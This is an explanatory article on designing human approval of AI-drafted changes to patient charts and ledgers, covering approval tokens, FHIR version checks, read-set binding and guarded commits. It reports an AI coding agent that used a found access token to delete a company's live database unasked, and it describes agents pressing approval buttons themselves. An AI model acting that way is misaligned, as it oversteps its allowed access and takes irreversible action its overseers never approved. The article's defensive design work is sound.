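# Human approval of AI-drafted changes to financial and medical records

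## What it means for a person to approve an AI's edit to a record

A hospital chart and a company's ledger are official records, meaning that other people act on their contents, usually without rechecking them. AI systems now draft changes to such records, including prescriptions, test orders, chart notes and bills. Usually, the software shows the draft to someone with the authority to make the change, and the change takes effect only if that person accepts it. The display of the proposed change is the *preview*, and the step at which software writes the change to the official record is the *commit*. The *approval* comes between the two and is the act of accepting the change with a person's credential (a password, a smartcard or a cryptographic key).

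How much an approval establishes depends mostly on systems the approver never sees. It also depends on whether the approver read the preview of the edit, which those systems can do very little to ensure.

A hospital patient, for example, takes 10 mg of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, once a day. An AI system reviews the morning's readings, which are still high, and drafts a change to 20 mg. The doctor sees the old and new doses side by side and presses "Approve". A nurse then brings the patient 20 mg at the next dose.

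Suppose a company receives a letter with a parts supplier's latest invoice, giving notice that the supplier has changed banks. An AI system reads the letter and drafts a change to the supplier's ledger entry, replacing the old account number with the new one. A clerk approves the change, and Friday's payment run sends everything the company owes the supplier to the new account, whether or not the supplier sent the letter. Fraudsters write such letters because changing that one field redirects every later payment.

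In both cases the edit has a *field set*, the exact list of record fields it changes, with their old and new values. The patient's field set contains only the dose, while the supplier's may contain the account number, the bank code and the account holder's name.

Rules on medical and financial records differ a good deal in their wording, but they commonly require records to show who made each change and to keep the earlier values. If a patient faints on Thursday, the doctor on call needs to know that the dose doubled on Tuesday and who doubled it. A chart showing only the current dose, "20 mg", would hide the most likely cause. If a payment to a supplier goes astray, an investigator needs the old account number, the time of the change and the login used to make it. A person also has to answer for the entry, because a medical board can't discipline software.

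Medical and financial records also overlap. Hospitals bill from their charts, so an AI-drafted note can lead to a claim. In TechTarget's *Navigating the regulatory pitfalls of AI charting*, Julie McGuire of the accounting firm BDO advised health systems to have proper oversight in place before submitting any AI-assisted bill or claim, to avoid upcoding (charging for a more expensive service than the patient received). She also noted that AI charting tools fall under HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

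### Six questions behind one button

A button marked "Approve" runs together at least six questions:

1. Did a person approve the change, or did a program?
2. Was it the right person, someone with the authority to make this change?
3. Did the software write the change that the person saw?
4. Was the record still the same at the commit as it was at the preview?
5. Did the software apply the change only once?
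6. Did the person read the preview?

They are worth separating because a system can get only five of the six right, and the log entry may look the same as if it had got all six.

When the answer to the first or second question is no, the failure is a *bypass*, a commit that no authorised person approved. In the simplest kind, a program holds the *write credential*, the key or account that lets it change the official record, and nothing enforces the approval step, so a bug or a misbehaving AI agent can write to the chart without anyone clicking. In a subtler kind, an AI agent operates the doctor's own logged-in screen and presses the approval button itself, which puts the doctor's name on a change she never saw. Password sharing between colleagues has much the same result.

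Companies often guard against the wrong approver with a *maker-checker* rule, which requires one person to enter a transaction and a different person to approve it. The rule is harder to apply when an AI drafts the transaction, because either the AI or the clerk who requested the draft could count as the maker. If the AI is the maker, one clerk can do what two used to do and still appear to comply. If the clerk is the maker, a second person has to approve the draft, which uses up some of the time the AI saved. The second reading seems closer to the rule's purpose, which was to have two people look at each transaction.

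*Substitution*, which belongs to the third question, occurs when the person approves one change and the software writes another. Someone may alter the draft after the person clicks approve. The software may also change fields that the preview leaves out. For example, a doctor may see "10 mg to 20 mg" while the same commit also moves the drug from once a day to twice a day, so the patient gets 40 mg a day. Or the screen itself may be wrong. *Display integrity* means that the screen shows exactly what the person will approve and the software will write. It is hard to secure because everything the approver knows about the change comes through that screen. A preview that shows the supplier's name and only the last four digits of the account is a minor failure of display integrity, even if no one has tampered with anything.

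The record can also change before the doctor approves the edit. The doctor opens the preview at 10:00, a colleague stops the lisinopril at 10:15, and the doctor approves the edit at 10:30. Her approval is a *stale approval*, one given for a record or surrounding facts that changed before the commit. Software can catch this case with a *state version*, a number or tag that changes each time the record changes. If the version at the commit differs from the version at the preview, the software refuses the write.

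But suppose that the lisinopril order stays at the same version, and a blood test showing high potassium arrives at a quarter past ten. Lisinopril tends to raise potassium, so the larger dose is now a bad idea. A check on the order alone will miss the test result, which belongs to the *read set*, the other records on which the decision depended but which the change does not edit. It is hard to decide how far the read set should extend, because a narrow set lets stale approvals through and a wide one makes the doctor start again after every new entry in a busy chart. Some of the facts behind a decision are also not in any record. If the supplier telephones to say that its bank has not changed, no version number changes until somebody writes that down.

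*Replay* is the use of one approval more than once. If the approval is for a payment, the company pays twice. Repeating a change that sets a field to a fixed value, such as a dose of 20 mg, does nothing if the field still has that value, but if the field has changed since, the repeat overwrites the newer value. Suppose the company discovers that the bank letter was a forgery and restores the old account number. If a faulty retry then sends the clerk's original approval through again, it puts the forger's account number back in the ledger under a genuine approval.

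The sixth failure is the *unread approval*, in which someone approves a change without reading the preview. It passes every technical test of a genuine approval, since the right person approved the right change to the current record and the change was committed once. *Review* means reading the preview and judging whether the change is right, and unlike approval, it leaves no direct record. A doctor who studied the potassium trend for two minutes leaves the same entry as one who pressed the button while talking to a relative. Reading doesn't fully solve the problem, because reviewers who read AI drafts still miss errors in them, and the preview may not contain what the reader needs. For example, the clerk can check every digit of the new account number against the letter without learning anything about who wrote it.

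### Hashes, signatures, single-use numbers and audit trails

Engineers have had good tools for some of these failures for decades. One is a *hash*, a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from data. Changing one digit of the account number produces a very different hash, and for a modern hash, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same string. A system can therefore compare the hash of what the clerk approved with the hash of what it is about to write.

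A *digital signature* is a value that someone computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. This ties an approval to a key, but tying the key to a person requires something more, such as a card the doctor carries and a PIN only she knows.

A *single-use number* (cryptographers say "nonce") is a number that a system issues for one approval and refuses to accept a second time. It is the standard defense against replay.

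Designers can combine the three with a state version in an *approval token*, a single-use, expiring proof that a named person approved one field set against one state version. The token guards against someone substituting a different change after the click, reusing an approval, or applying it to a record that has since changed. It does not stop a program that can write to the record without presenting a token. It also does not catch a change that the screen displayed wrongly, because the signature on that change is still valid.

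An *audit trail* lets people review changes after they are made. It is a running log of who changed which field, when, and from what value to what, and ordinary users cannot edit it. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, a post for the trade association of electronic health record (EHR) companies, say audit logging is one of the few capabilities that practically every certified product has. They think current logs are inadequate for AI agents, meaning systems that plan, act, check the result and continue until the task is finished or handed over. A manager can watch a person work, but an agent acts too fast for anyone to follow, so in their view the log itself has to serve as the means of supervision. It must therefore record a sequence of steps that someone can reconstruct, not just who accessed which record and when.

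That is sensible for the agent's part of the work, but it adds little about the human's part, because it leaves out what the doctor was thinking between seeing the preview and clicking.

### AI drafting in 2026

Two major vendors of hospital record systems released order-drafting tools in the same week of February 2026. On 2 February, according to Becker's Hospital Review, Oracle Health expanded its Clinical AI Agent to automatically create orders for lab tests, imaging, prescriptions, referrals and follow-up appointments during a patient's visit. Two days later, Epic released AI Charting, which listens to the visit, drafts the note and suggests orders in real time. TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026) reported that at least seven healthcare organisations were already using it and that Epic expected more within days.

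Accounts of AI Charting differ on what it does with orders. In one it "suggests" them, and in another it "recommends" them. An Epic vice president later described the tool as a passive scribe that helps with "placing orders", and by March, in TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, it "queues up" orders. A suggested order is a line of text, a queued order is one click away from taking effect, and a placed order is in force. "Automating the creation of orders" could mean either queuing or placing them, so the wording alone doesn't show when the doctor approves them. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, a 2026 paper, describes clinical deployments generally as remaining substantially under human supervision, so a clinician probably still signs.

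Epic also said in March that more than 85% of its customers used its AI in some capacity. That figure covers every AI feature the company sells, so the share who let AI draft orders could be much smaller. One feature already seems to go further than drafting. Jackie Gerhart, Epic's chief medical officer, told TechTarget about a tool that reads chest X-ray reports for incidental findings, adds them to the patient's record and can schedule the follow-up appointment. She didn't mention a confirming click, though the product may well have one.

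The same hospitals also provide a financial example, in billing. Epic's billing AI, Penny, reportedly cut the time that Summit Health in New Jersey needed to submit prior authorisations for medication (requests for an insurer's consent before treatment) by 42%, and Epic wants future versions to complete coding and appeal submissions independently. Medical billing differs from accounting and banking, however, and Penny is not evidence that companies let AI draft changes to a supplier's bank details, so that example remains only an illustration.

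In October, Epic launched Connectors, which lets its AI agents find information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). A person approving an edit may now preview it in one system before it is committed in another, and a state version in the first system doesn't necessarily cover a record in the second.

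Agents that do whole jobs unaided were less advanced. Roberts and Kowalczyk cite an evaluation of long healthcare workflows, including prior authorisation, in which agents completed the whole task only a fraction of the time and did worse when they had to repeat it several times in a row. They also ask who is responsible for an insurer's refusal a week later if nobody reviewed the submission, when the agent was built so that people could skip that review.

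### Where human-confirmed execution sits

The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* stresses that drafting an order for a clinician's approval and placing the order autonomously are different levels of agency. Liu and Liu (2026) turn that difference into a scale of five levels in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a November viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The names of the levels below are theirs, and the examples roughly apply the levels to the patient on lisinopril.

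| Level | Name | The lisinopril dose at that level |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software displays the blood-pressure readings. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends a higher dose, and the doctor writes the order. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the order for 20 mg, which takes effect once the doctor approves it. |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It changes the dose by itself, within limits that the hospital has set. |
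| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages the blood pressure over months and adapts what it does as results come in. |

The approvals discussed here are all at level A2. Liu and Liu call the boundary below A2 the action-enablement boundary. From A2 upwards, the software prepares something executable, and at A2 it may release it only on an "explicit, informed, case-specific" authorisation. The delegation boundary is above A2, and past it the software acts without anyone authorising the particular case at the time. A level applies to a task and an action within one workflow, not to a whole product. Epic's software could therefore be at A2 for a drafted prescription and at A3 for follow-up appointments if nobody confirms them one by one.

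The three adjectives largely match the six questions. A bypass is not explicit authorisation, and substitution, stale approval and replay each break the link to the specific case. Unread approval is not informed, and "informed" is the one adjective that no log can confirm. If the adjectives are applied strictly, a ward where doctors approve every draft unread is formally at A2 but in practice close to A3, without the limits and evidence a hospital would want before deliberately delegating the task. Liu and Liu propose controls for effective human review, and for withholding, downgrading or suspending actions when the conditions behind them fail. Their article is a proposal, however, and they say that applying the scale to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios does not establish that any of them is reliable, and that independent evaluation is still needed to determine whether different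 people would assign the same levels.

The American Medical Association released a framework in October for AI agents that perform clinical functions. It is not binding, according to Kallur's summary in the *National Law Review*. Under the framework, providers should define what the AI system may do, under what conditions, and what "human or institutional" oversight is needed for safe use. The system's authority is based on evidence, lasts only as long as its performance justifies it, and can change as the risk or the technology changes. The word "institutional" allows arrangements in which no one approves each case, so the framework alone does not commit a hospital to A2. Liu and Liu likewise treat greater autonomy as optional and think that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks.

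A hospital or company that chooses A2 must still decide when to require approval. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* says oversight is most meaningful before a high-consequence or irreversible action, and least meaningful when added as a nominal final review. The commit can often be undone. The doctor can change the dose back to 10 mg until the nurse hands over the tablets, and the clerk can restore the old account number until Friday's payment run. If the company phones the supplier before the run, using the number it already had, it can catch a forged letter that the preview, the signature and the version check all missed.

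## An approval token for a change of medication dose

The lisinopril order changes only one number, so it makes an approval token easy to follow. The design below uses standard parts. Several groups published similar designs in 2026, mostly for AI agents that write code or process invoices. The identifiers, times and hash values in the example are invented.

At 10 a.m., the hospital's system holds version 7 of the order `MedicationRequest/204`, which sets the dose at 10 mg once a day. The AI system has just drafted a change to the dose, raising it to 20 mg.

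### From the draft to a hash

A program freezes the draft before anyone sees it, by storing a copy that neither the AI nor a person can edit. Any later correction, even of a spelling, makes a new draft that needs its own preview. The frozen proposal, P, names the record, its state version and the field set:

```
P = (r, v, F)

r = MedicationRequest/204      the record
v = 7                          its state version
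F = { dose: 10 mg → 20 mg }    the field set
```

The version must be the one the program used to generate the preview. If the program looks up the version only when the doctor clicks, and a colleague has edited the order while the doctor was reading, the program will attach her approval to version 8, which she never saw.

Although version 7 of the order already gives the current dose, the old value is worth including because AI systems misread charts. If the AI's draft gives the current dose as 15 mg, the program can compare that with the order, find 10 mg, and stop the draft before it reaches the doctor.

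Two copies of one proposal can differ as text, for instance in their spacing or in the order of their fields, and any such difference changes the hash. The program therefore needs a standard form. JSON is the text format in which most web software exchanges data, and Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, set out a standard form for it. Their rules sort the field names, remove the spaces between items, fix one way of writing each number and piece of text, and turn the result into bytes in one agreed encoding. Lists keep their original order. The proposal becomes a single line:

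```
{"fields":[{"new":"20 mg","old":"10 mg","path":"dose"}],"record":"MedicationRequest/204","version":"7"}
```

(A real order nests the dose several levels deeper, which makes no difference here.)

The standard form turns 4.50 into 4.5 and rounds any number with more digits than ordinary computer arithmetic can hold, so two different numbers can give the same hash. If a program writes 17-digit account numbers as JSON numbers, 12345678901234567 and 12345678901234568 both become 12345678901234568, and a clerk's approval of one account could pass for approval of the other. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text in quotation marks, which keeps every digit, and the example does the same with the dose.

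The program then computes the hash, where `canon` is the standard form and `H` is a modern hash function such as SHA-256:

```
h = H(canon(P)) = 9c41…e07b
```

### What the doctor signs

The program also draws the preview from P, so the doctor reads "Lisinopril once a day: 10 mg → 20 mg". At 10:09 she presses "Approve", and her key signs the hash together with three other values:

```
T = (h, a, e, n, s)

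h = 9c41…e07b                    hash of the proposal
a = dr-0417                      the approver
e = 10:14                        expiry time
n = 58213                        single-use number
s = Sign(key of a; h, a, e, n)   the signature
```

Some hospitals would have a server sign for her after she logs in, which makes the token only as trustworthy as the login. With either arrangement, the signature alone does not show that a person pressed the button.

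*Loop Engineering* (2026) uses a similar object for AI agents that write software. It is a receipt that lists the approver, action, target, version, scope, time of issue and whether anyone has used it. Approval for one version of a plan does not cover the next, and permission to act on a test system does not cover the live one. The receipt doesn't list old and new values, and for code it probably doesn't need to, because programmers usually identify a version of proposed code by a hash of its contents. But "Version 7" of a medication order identifies only what the order said before the edit, so the token has to cover the proposed values separately.

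Many approval messages contain much less. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a format for reviewing what AI agents put into long-term memory. The reviewer sees a comparison between the proposed entry and the current state. The reply contains a yes or no, the reviewer's identity, the time and an optional reason. It does not identify the comparison or the state it was made against, so the surrounding software has to track which proposed entry each reply refers to.

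### The check at the commit

At 10:10 a commit program receives a proposal P′ = (r′, v′, F′) and the token. It does not assume that P′ is the proposal the doctor saw. It writes the change only if all six of these conditions hold:

```
1. s is a's genuine signature on (h, a, e, n)
2. a may change r′
3. now < e
4. n is not in Used
5. H(canon(P′)) = h
6. current version of r′ = v′

then, in one step: write F′ and add n to Used
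```

The fifth condition means hashing the proposal again from scratch. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has the same rule in its design for agents that can reach one record through several interfaces. The commit program converts the action to standard form a second time and recomputes the hash, even if the caller reports that nothing has changed.

| What happens | What the commit program finds | Failed condition | Result |
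|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | Everything matches | None | Dose becomes 20 mg, order moves to version 8 |
| Someone changes 20 mg to 40 mg after the click | Hash is 1b7d…93c2 | 5 | No write |
| Someone adds "twice a day" to the field set | Hash is e650…2fa8 | 5 | No write |
| A program sends the same token again at 10:12 | 58213 is in Used, and the order is at version 8 | 4 and 6 | No second write |
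| A colleague lowers the dose to 5 mg at 10:06 | Order is at version 8 | 6 | No write |
| The token arrives at 10:20 | Expiry was 10:14 | 3 | No write |

The repeated token fails both checks, because its single-use number has already been used and the first write moved the order to version 8. The version check is therefore enough to stop replay of a change to an existing record, and the single-use number adds little. The number matters when the commit creates a new record, such as a prescription or a bank payment, because there is no earlier version to compare.

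A version number also catches a case that comparing doses would miss. Suppose a colleague raises the dose to 15 mg at 10:03, then puts it back to 10 mg at 10:06. The old value in the field set matches the order again, but the order is now at version 9, so the commit program rejects the write. This will sometimes annoy the doctor for no reason, but it could also prompt her to ask why her colleague changed his mind.

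The last line of the check includes the words "in one step" because if the program compares versions and then writes a fifth of a second later, it can overwrite an edit a colleague made in between. Keeping the list of used numbers consistent with the order is harder, since the two may be in different databases. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built a program called EffectMatch that ties each approval of an AI agent's action to one execution and marks the approval as used before the action begins. If the program crashes between marking the approval and acting, the approval is used up but the record is unchanged, so somebody has to approve again. Marking the approval as used afterwards would risk doing the action twice.

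The network can also lose a reply. The commit may succeed at 10:10 but the confirmation never arrive, so the doctor's screen cannot show whether the order is for 10 mg or 20 mg. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* treats that outcome as unknown. It requires the caller to look up the original request by its identifier and forbids sending an equivalent new action on the assumption that the first one failed. Resending the lisinopril change is fairly safe, because the commit program refuses the second write if the first succeeded. The software can then read version 8 to find out whose change it contains.

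### The version check in FHIR

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is the standard through which much health software reads and writes records over the web. HL7, the organisation that publishes it, specifies a version check that does most of the work of condition 6. When a program reads the order, the server sends the version number in a header called an ETag. When the program writes the order back, it quotes that number in an If-Match header:

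```
GET /MedicationRequest/204
    reply:  ETag: W/"7"

PUT /MedicationRequest/204
If-Match: W/"7"
    reply if the order is still at version 7:  200 OK, ETag: W/"8"
    reply if it is not:                        412 Precondition Failed
```

The `W/` marks the tag as "weak", meaning that copies with the same tag are equivalent but may not match byte for byte. When the server returns error 412, it leaves the order unchanged. HL7 lets servers number versions as they like, provided that no two versions of the same record share a number, so an old tag can never become valid again. Google Cloud's *Prevent FHIR resource conflicts using ETags* describes the same refusal when a program tries to update a record that another program has changed since the first one read it.

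The standard does not require a server to do any of this. HL7 says servers should support versions fully, but also that many working systems don't and can't easily be rebuilt, so it allows servers with no versions. Each server publishes which of three levels it supports: no versions, versions, or versions with checked updates. The token requires the third. A server can also make the check mandatory by returning a 400 error for any update without an If-Match header. This seems well worth doing, because otherwise one program that omits the header can overwrite everybody else's edits.

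The error codes also vary. According to the NHS's *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API*, every update to the Spine, which connects health records across England, requires If-Match. The Spine returns 409 when the version is wrong and 412 when the header is missing. An earlier draft of FHIR also used 412 for the missing header. HL7's change request *HTTP Error codes for conflict management are backwards* pointed out that the general web standard reserves 412 for a condition that the client sets, and HL7 marked the argument as persuasive. A commit program written for only one of the two conventions may report a stale approval to the doctor as a technical fault.

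A doctor might approve two changes to a patient's records at once, raising the lisinopril dose and stopping a potassium supplement, and would not want only one of them made. FHIR can group changes into a transaction, in which all of them succeed or none do. Toft (2021), in *Support for Versions for entities in a Bundle*, a question on the FHIR developers' forum, asked how to make such a group fail if any record in it had changed. The answer was to use a field called `ifMatch` on each entry, and HL7's example transaction includes an entry with this field. A hospital should test that its server checks the field inside transactions as well as on single updates.

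Two habits that suit ordinary FHIR programs don't suit approvals. One is retrying after error 412. HL7 expects a program to cope with the refusal, "usually by trying again", which means reading the latest version, applying its change to that, and writing once more. This is sensible for a program synchronising addresses, but for the lisinopril order it would apply a change that the doctor approved against 10 mg to an order that a colleague had just cut to 5 mg. The refusal should lead to a new preview instead. *Position* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) has a similar rule for AI-written code, under which a proposal whose starting point has changed must be compared with the new state or rebuilt on it before anyone accepts it.

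The other habit is sending whole records with PUT, which replaces the entire order, including the parts that nobody meant to change. If the AI supplies the full replacement, it can change the instructions to the pharmacist along with the dose. The commit program should build the replacement itself from version 7 plus the approved field set, or it can use PATCH, which sends only the changes. HL7 requires servers that support PATCH to support the version check for it.

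### The guarantee and its assumptions

The design supports a definite claim.

**Proposition.** Suppose the commit program writes field set *F* to record *r* on *a*'s approval. Then *a*'s credential was used to approve exactly *F* for some version *v* of *r*. When the write happened, *r* was still at version *v*, the approval had not expired, and no earlier write had used it.

It holds on these assumptions:

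1. Every write to the record goes through the commit program. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, arrange this by letting only that program hold the write credential.
2. Nobody can forge the signature or find two proposals with the same hash, and nobody but the approver can use her key.
3. Two proposals that would change the record differently never have the same standard form.
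4. The version changes with every edit to the record, and the server compares versions and writes in one step.
5. The list of used numbers survives crashes, and the commit program's clock is right.
6. The server stores exactly the fields that the commit program sends.

The program writes only if all six conditions of the check hold. Because the hashes match, the proposal at the commit is the same as the one in the token, by assumptions 2 and 3. The signature shows that a's key approved it, and the version comparison shows that the record had not changed. The list of used numbers rules out a repeat, and the clock rules out a late arrival. By assumption 6, the stored change is the one sent.

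The proposition is about what a credential approved. To say that the doctor *saw* the change, we need a seventh assumption, display integrity, which means that her screen showed P correctly. Even then, neither the assumptions nor the conclusion cover whether she read the preview.

Assumption 3 matters more than it appears to, as the example of the two account numbers showed. Assumption 6 often fails in practice. The proposition also covers only record r, which is a large omission in medicine.

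### A new kidney result

At 10:05, while the doctor is reading the preview, the laboratory files a new result for the patient's creatinine, a blood measure of how well the kidneys work. It is far worse than Monday's. Lisinopril leaves the body through the kidneys and can put further strain on them when they are failing, so doubling the dose is now probably a mistake. The doctor hasn't seen the result, and she approves the change at 10:09.

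FHIR keeps laboratory results in separate records, so the order is still at version 7. All six conditions hold, and the commit program writes the 20 mg dose even though the approval is stale.

The remedy is to bind the read set too. Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, takes this idea from optimistic concurrency control, a database method that Kung and Robinson described in 1981. A program reads data without locking it, does its work, and checks just before writing whether anything it read has changed. If so, it discards the work and starts again. Salas applies this method to AI agents, which may spend hours on a proposal, and adds the agent's own parts to the read set, including the versions of the model, instructions and tools behind the draft. If hospital staff withdrew a model at 10:05 because it got doses wrong, a draft it made at 10:00 would then fail at the commit, even if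 the patient's chart had not changed.

The same problem arises in finance. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that approves an invoice for payment and shortly afterwards puts the supplier on a blocklist. The invoice has not changed, but EffectMatch rejects the payment because its approvals also cover the surrounding state, which here includes whether the supplier is on the blocklist.

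Binding the creatinine result takes more than adding its version to the hash. Laboratories usually file a new result as a new record, and HL7 itself uses a client posting a new lab result as an example of creating one. Monday's result is still there, at version 1, exactly as the doctor saw it. A check on that version passes. Database specialists call the newcomer a phantom, a record that did not exist when the program first looked. To catch it, the token has to bind the question along with the answer:

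```
R = { latest creatinine for this patient:   Observation/881, version 1
      latest potassium for this patient:    Observation/882, version 1
      allergy list:                         List/31, version 12 }

h = H(canon(r, v, F, R))
```

At commit time, the program runs each query again. The latest creatinine is now `Observation/907`, so the hash is different and the doctor gets a new preview that includes the new result.

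FHIR offers less help with this than with the order itself. The specification lists If-Match for updates and patches but not for reads, and within a transaction the server performs reads after writes. FHIR appears to have no standard way to tell a server to write an order only if a given search still returns the same results. The commit program can run the searches immediately before the write, which shrinks the gap from ten minutes to perhaps a fraction of a second. Closing the gap completely would require a check inside the record system.

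Somebody also has to decide what belongs in R. A program can log every record that the AI retrieved, but the log may include half the chart, and it omits whatever the doctor looked at on her own. A hospital pharmacist could write a short list for each drug, which for lisinopril might contain creatinine, potassium, blood pressure, allergies and pregnancy status. In Salas's design, each proposal includes a list of its own dependencies, but his tests did not establish that these lists are complete.

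### What a wider read set costs

The cost of binding more records can be estimated roughly. Suppose each bound record changes at random about once in eight hours, independently of the others, and that review and commit together take ten minutes. If λ is the rate of change, t the time and k the number of bound records, then:

```
P(approval expires) = 1 − e^(−kλt)

λ = 1/8 per hour,  t = 1/6 hour,  λt = 1/48

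k = 1:    1 − e^(−1/48)   ≈ 2%
k = 20:   1 − e^(−20/48)  ≈ 34%
```

If the doctor starts again after each failure, and the chance of failure stays the same, she needs an average of e^(kλt) previews for each change that goes through. The figures in the table are illustrative, calculated from the assumed rates rather than measured at a hospital.

| Bound records | Approvals that expire in 10 minutes | Previews per completed change | Approvals that expire in 2 minutes |
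|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.02 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.1 | 2% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.2 | 4% |
| 20 | 34% | 1.5 | 8% |
| 50 | 65% | 2.8 | 19% |

Real charts would differ from the formula's estimate in both directions. Laboratories report many results together, so one blood sample may change eight records at once and cause one expiry, where the formula counts eight separate risks. But results also tend to come back around the morning round, when doctors are approving orders, so the rate of changes at that hour could be several times the daily average.

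Most of these expiries would also be false alarms. If a third of approvals fail and nearly all the new entries are harmless, doctors will probably learn to press "Approve" again without looking, which defeats the purpose of the check.

Binding the token to a condition instead of a version can reduce false alarms. For lisinopril, the token could require the latest creatinine to be below a limit set by the hospital. A new result would then stop the write only if it was over the limit. However, somebody has to write and maintain a rule for each drug, and a limit does not always capture a doctor's reasons. For example, a creatinine result can be under the limit and still have doubled since Monday. Salas's stricter commit service rejects a proposal if any fact relevant to it has changed, then separately checks the content of the remaining proposals. It ignores unrelated changes, such as a new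 entry in another patient's chart.

Another way is to make the second preview quicker to review. The software can show the doctor only what is new, such as "Creatinine result filed at 10:05", above the unchanged dose. If she needs two minutes this time, the chance of a further expiry with twenty bound records drops from 34% to 8%. Shortening the token's expiry time helps much less, because the risky period starts when the program draws the preview, and in this example nine of the ten minutes had passed before the token existed.

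### Changes that nobody previewed

The token covers what the commit program sends, but that change can cause others inside the record system. A *database trigger* is a rule that makes further changes whenever a certain field changes. An *order set* is a group of orders that a hospital keeps together, so that changing one can add or cancel others. When the lisinopril dose goes up, the hospital's order set might add a potassium test for next week and stop a potassium supplement. Both changes may be good for the patient, but the doctor didn't see them in the preview and the hash doesn't cover them.

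A FHIR server may also alter the order. HL7 explains that a server can drop items it doesn't support, add information inferred from other records, or ignore changes from a source it doesn't trust for that kind of data. HL7 says that altering data before storage should not be considered normal, and warns that any such change invalidates a digital signature on the data. The token in this example would not reveal such a change, because its signature covers the proposal and stays valid even if the server alters the order.

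Zhang and colleagues built EffectMatch for this problem. Their example is invoice 4711, whose status a company agrees to change from pending to paid. A trigger in the database adds a notification at the same time. They write A for the set of changes that someone approved and E for the set that actually happened:

```
A = { invoice 4711, status: pending → paid }
E = { invoice 4711, status: pending → paid;
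      new notification about 4711 }

E complete and E = A         exact
E complete and E ≠ A         diverged
E not known to be complete   indeterminate
```

The third outcome is needed because a program can't establish that E equals A if it might have missed a change. EffectMatch therefore first checks that it can observe or block every route by which the action could leave a lasting change, and it doesn't run the action if it finds a route it can neither observe nor block. Otherwise, it carries out the action inside an open database transaction, forces any delayed triggers to run, and collects the resulting changes from an audit log. It commits the transaction if E equals A. If they differ, it rolls everything back, so the invoice is still pending and no notification exists.

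The researchers tested EffectMatch on three public database tasks, running each three times per condition. When they planted triggers that made an extra write, the database committed that write in all nine runs without a check on the outcome and in none with EffectMatch. EffectMatch also allowed all nine runs without a planted fault. A safeguard that instead inspects the command before it runs blocked all nine unapproved writes when they were visible in the command, but it could not detect those made by a trigger. In twelve simulated shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, planted changes to extra fields got through in all 36 runs without the outcome check and in none with it.

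These are small tests on faults that the researchers planted themselves, and none used medical records, so they are better evidence that the method can work than of how often it would. The method also needs a database that lets a program inspect a change before it becomes final, and a hospital's record system may not let an outside program do that. An ordinary FHIR update takes effect as soon as the server accepts it. The commit program can ask the server to return the order as stored and can check the history of related records for other changes, but if it finds a problem then, it can only raise an alarm or propose a correction.

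A simpler way to handle side effects that a hospital can predict is to put them in the field set. The program works out what the order set will do, adds the potassium test and the stopped supplement to P so that the hash covers them, and shows them in the preview with everything else. This makes the preview longer, and the doctor has to find the new dose among several routine lines.

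## Guarded commits: making the approval a condition of the write

An approval token protects a record only if every write goes through the commit program, and in many systems some writes bypass it. Often the system only logs a person's approval and doesn't check for it before writing, so an AI agent can pay an invoice without approval, and nobody finds out until an investigator reads the log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues attribute this to the separation of approval from the write, which began with agents. A programmer who approved a colleague's code typically merged it into the main copy with her own login, so the same credential covered both. Now an agent may hold the credential for the merge while she reads the code in another window.

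In their design, the guarded commit, the commit program writes a change only after finding a matching approval in the *approval ledger*. This ledger, which is unrelated to a company's ledger of accounts, records every decision, and programs can add entries but cannot change existing ones. Each entry identifies the change, the steps that led to it and the rules in force at the time. A log line reading "Alice approved" would be too vague because it identifies none of these.

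### Keeping the write credential from the agent

Guarded commits don't help if the agent can reach the record by another route. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that in April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms depend on. In an account from Railway, the company that hosted the database, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to call the deletion command directly. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Anyone who deleted a database through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the direct command took effect at once. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem, and nobody had told it to delete anything. Railway recovered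 the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the direct command.

Railway had built its safeguards into the screens that people use, and the agent didn't use them. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run an agent's commands with the user's own credentials within reach, so the same thing could happen to an approval check. They suggest three ways to confine the write credential:

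- The system issues a short-lived token for one particular change, and only the commit program receives it.
- The network blocks the agent from reaching the record system except through the commit program.
- The agent runs in a sandbox (a closed-off part of the computer) where it cannot read the credential and can only ask for a write.

Whether a given product enforces any of these is a problem they leave to whoever installs it.

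Some banking software already lets a customer choose whether a program can send payments or only request them. Mercury's *Send Money*, a page for programmers who connect to the company's business accounts, describes two commands. One sends a payment immediately, without running the customer's approval rules. Mercury accepts it only from network addresses the customer has listed, which limits where a payment order can come from but doesn't show that anyone approved it. The other command only queues the payment. According to Mercury's *Request to send money*, a person with permission to send money must then approve it in the web interface, and that person cannot be the one who created the program's access token. A company that gives its AI agent only the second kind of access can keep it from sending payments without approval, and doesn't have to build anything to do so.

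Hospitals can build on a similar division. HL7's *order-sign* describes the moment when a clinician is about to sign an order. The order has all its details by then, including dose and route, but is still a draft. A hospital could therefore limit the AI's credential to creating drafts. It would also have to check that the AI can't put an order into force through another account on the same server, such as an old one for importing data.

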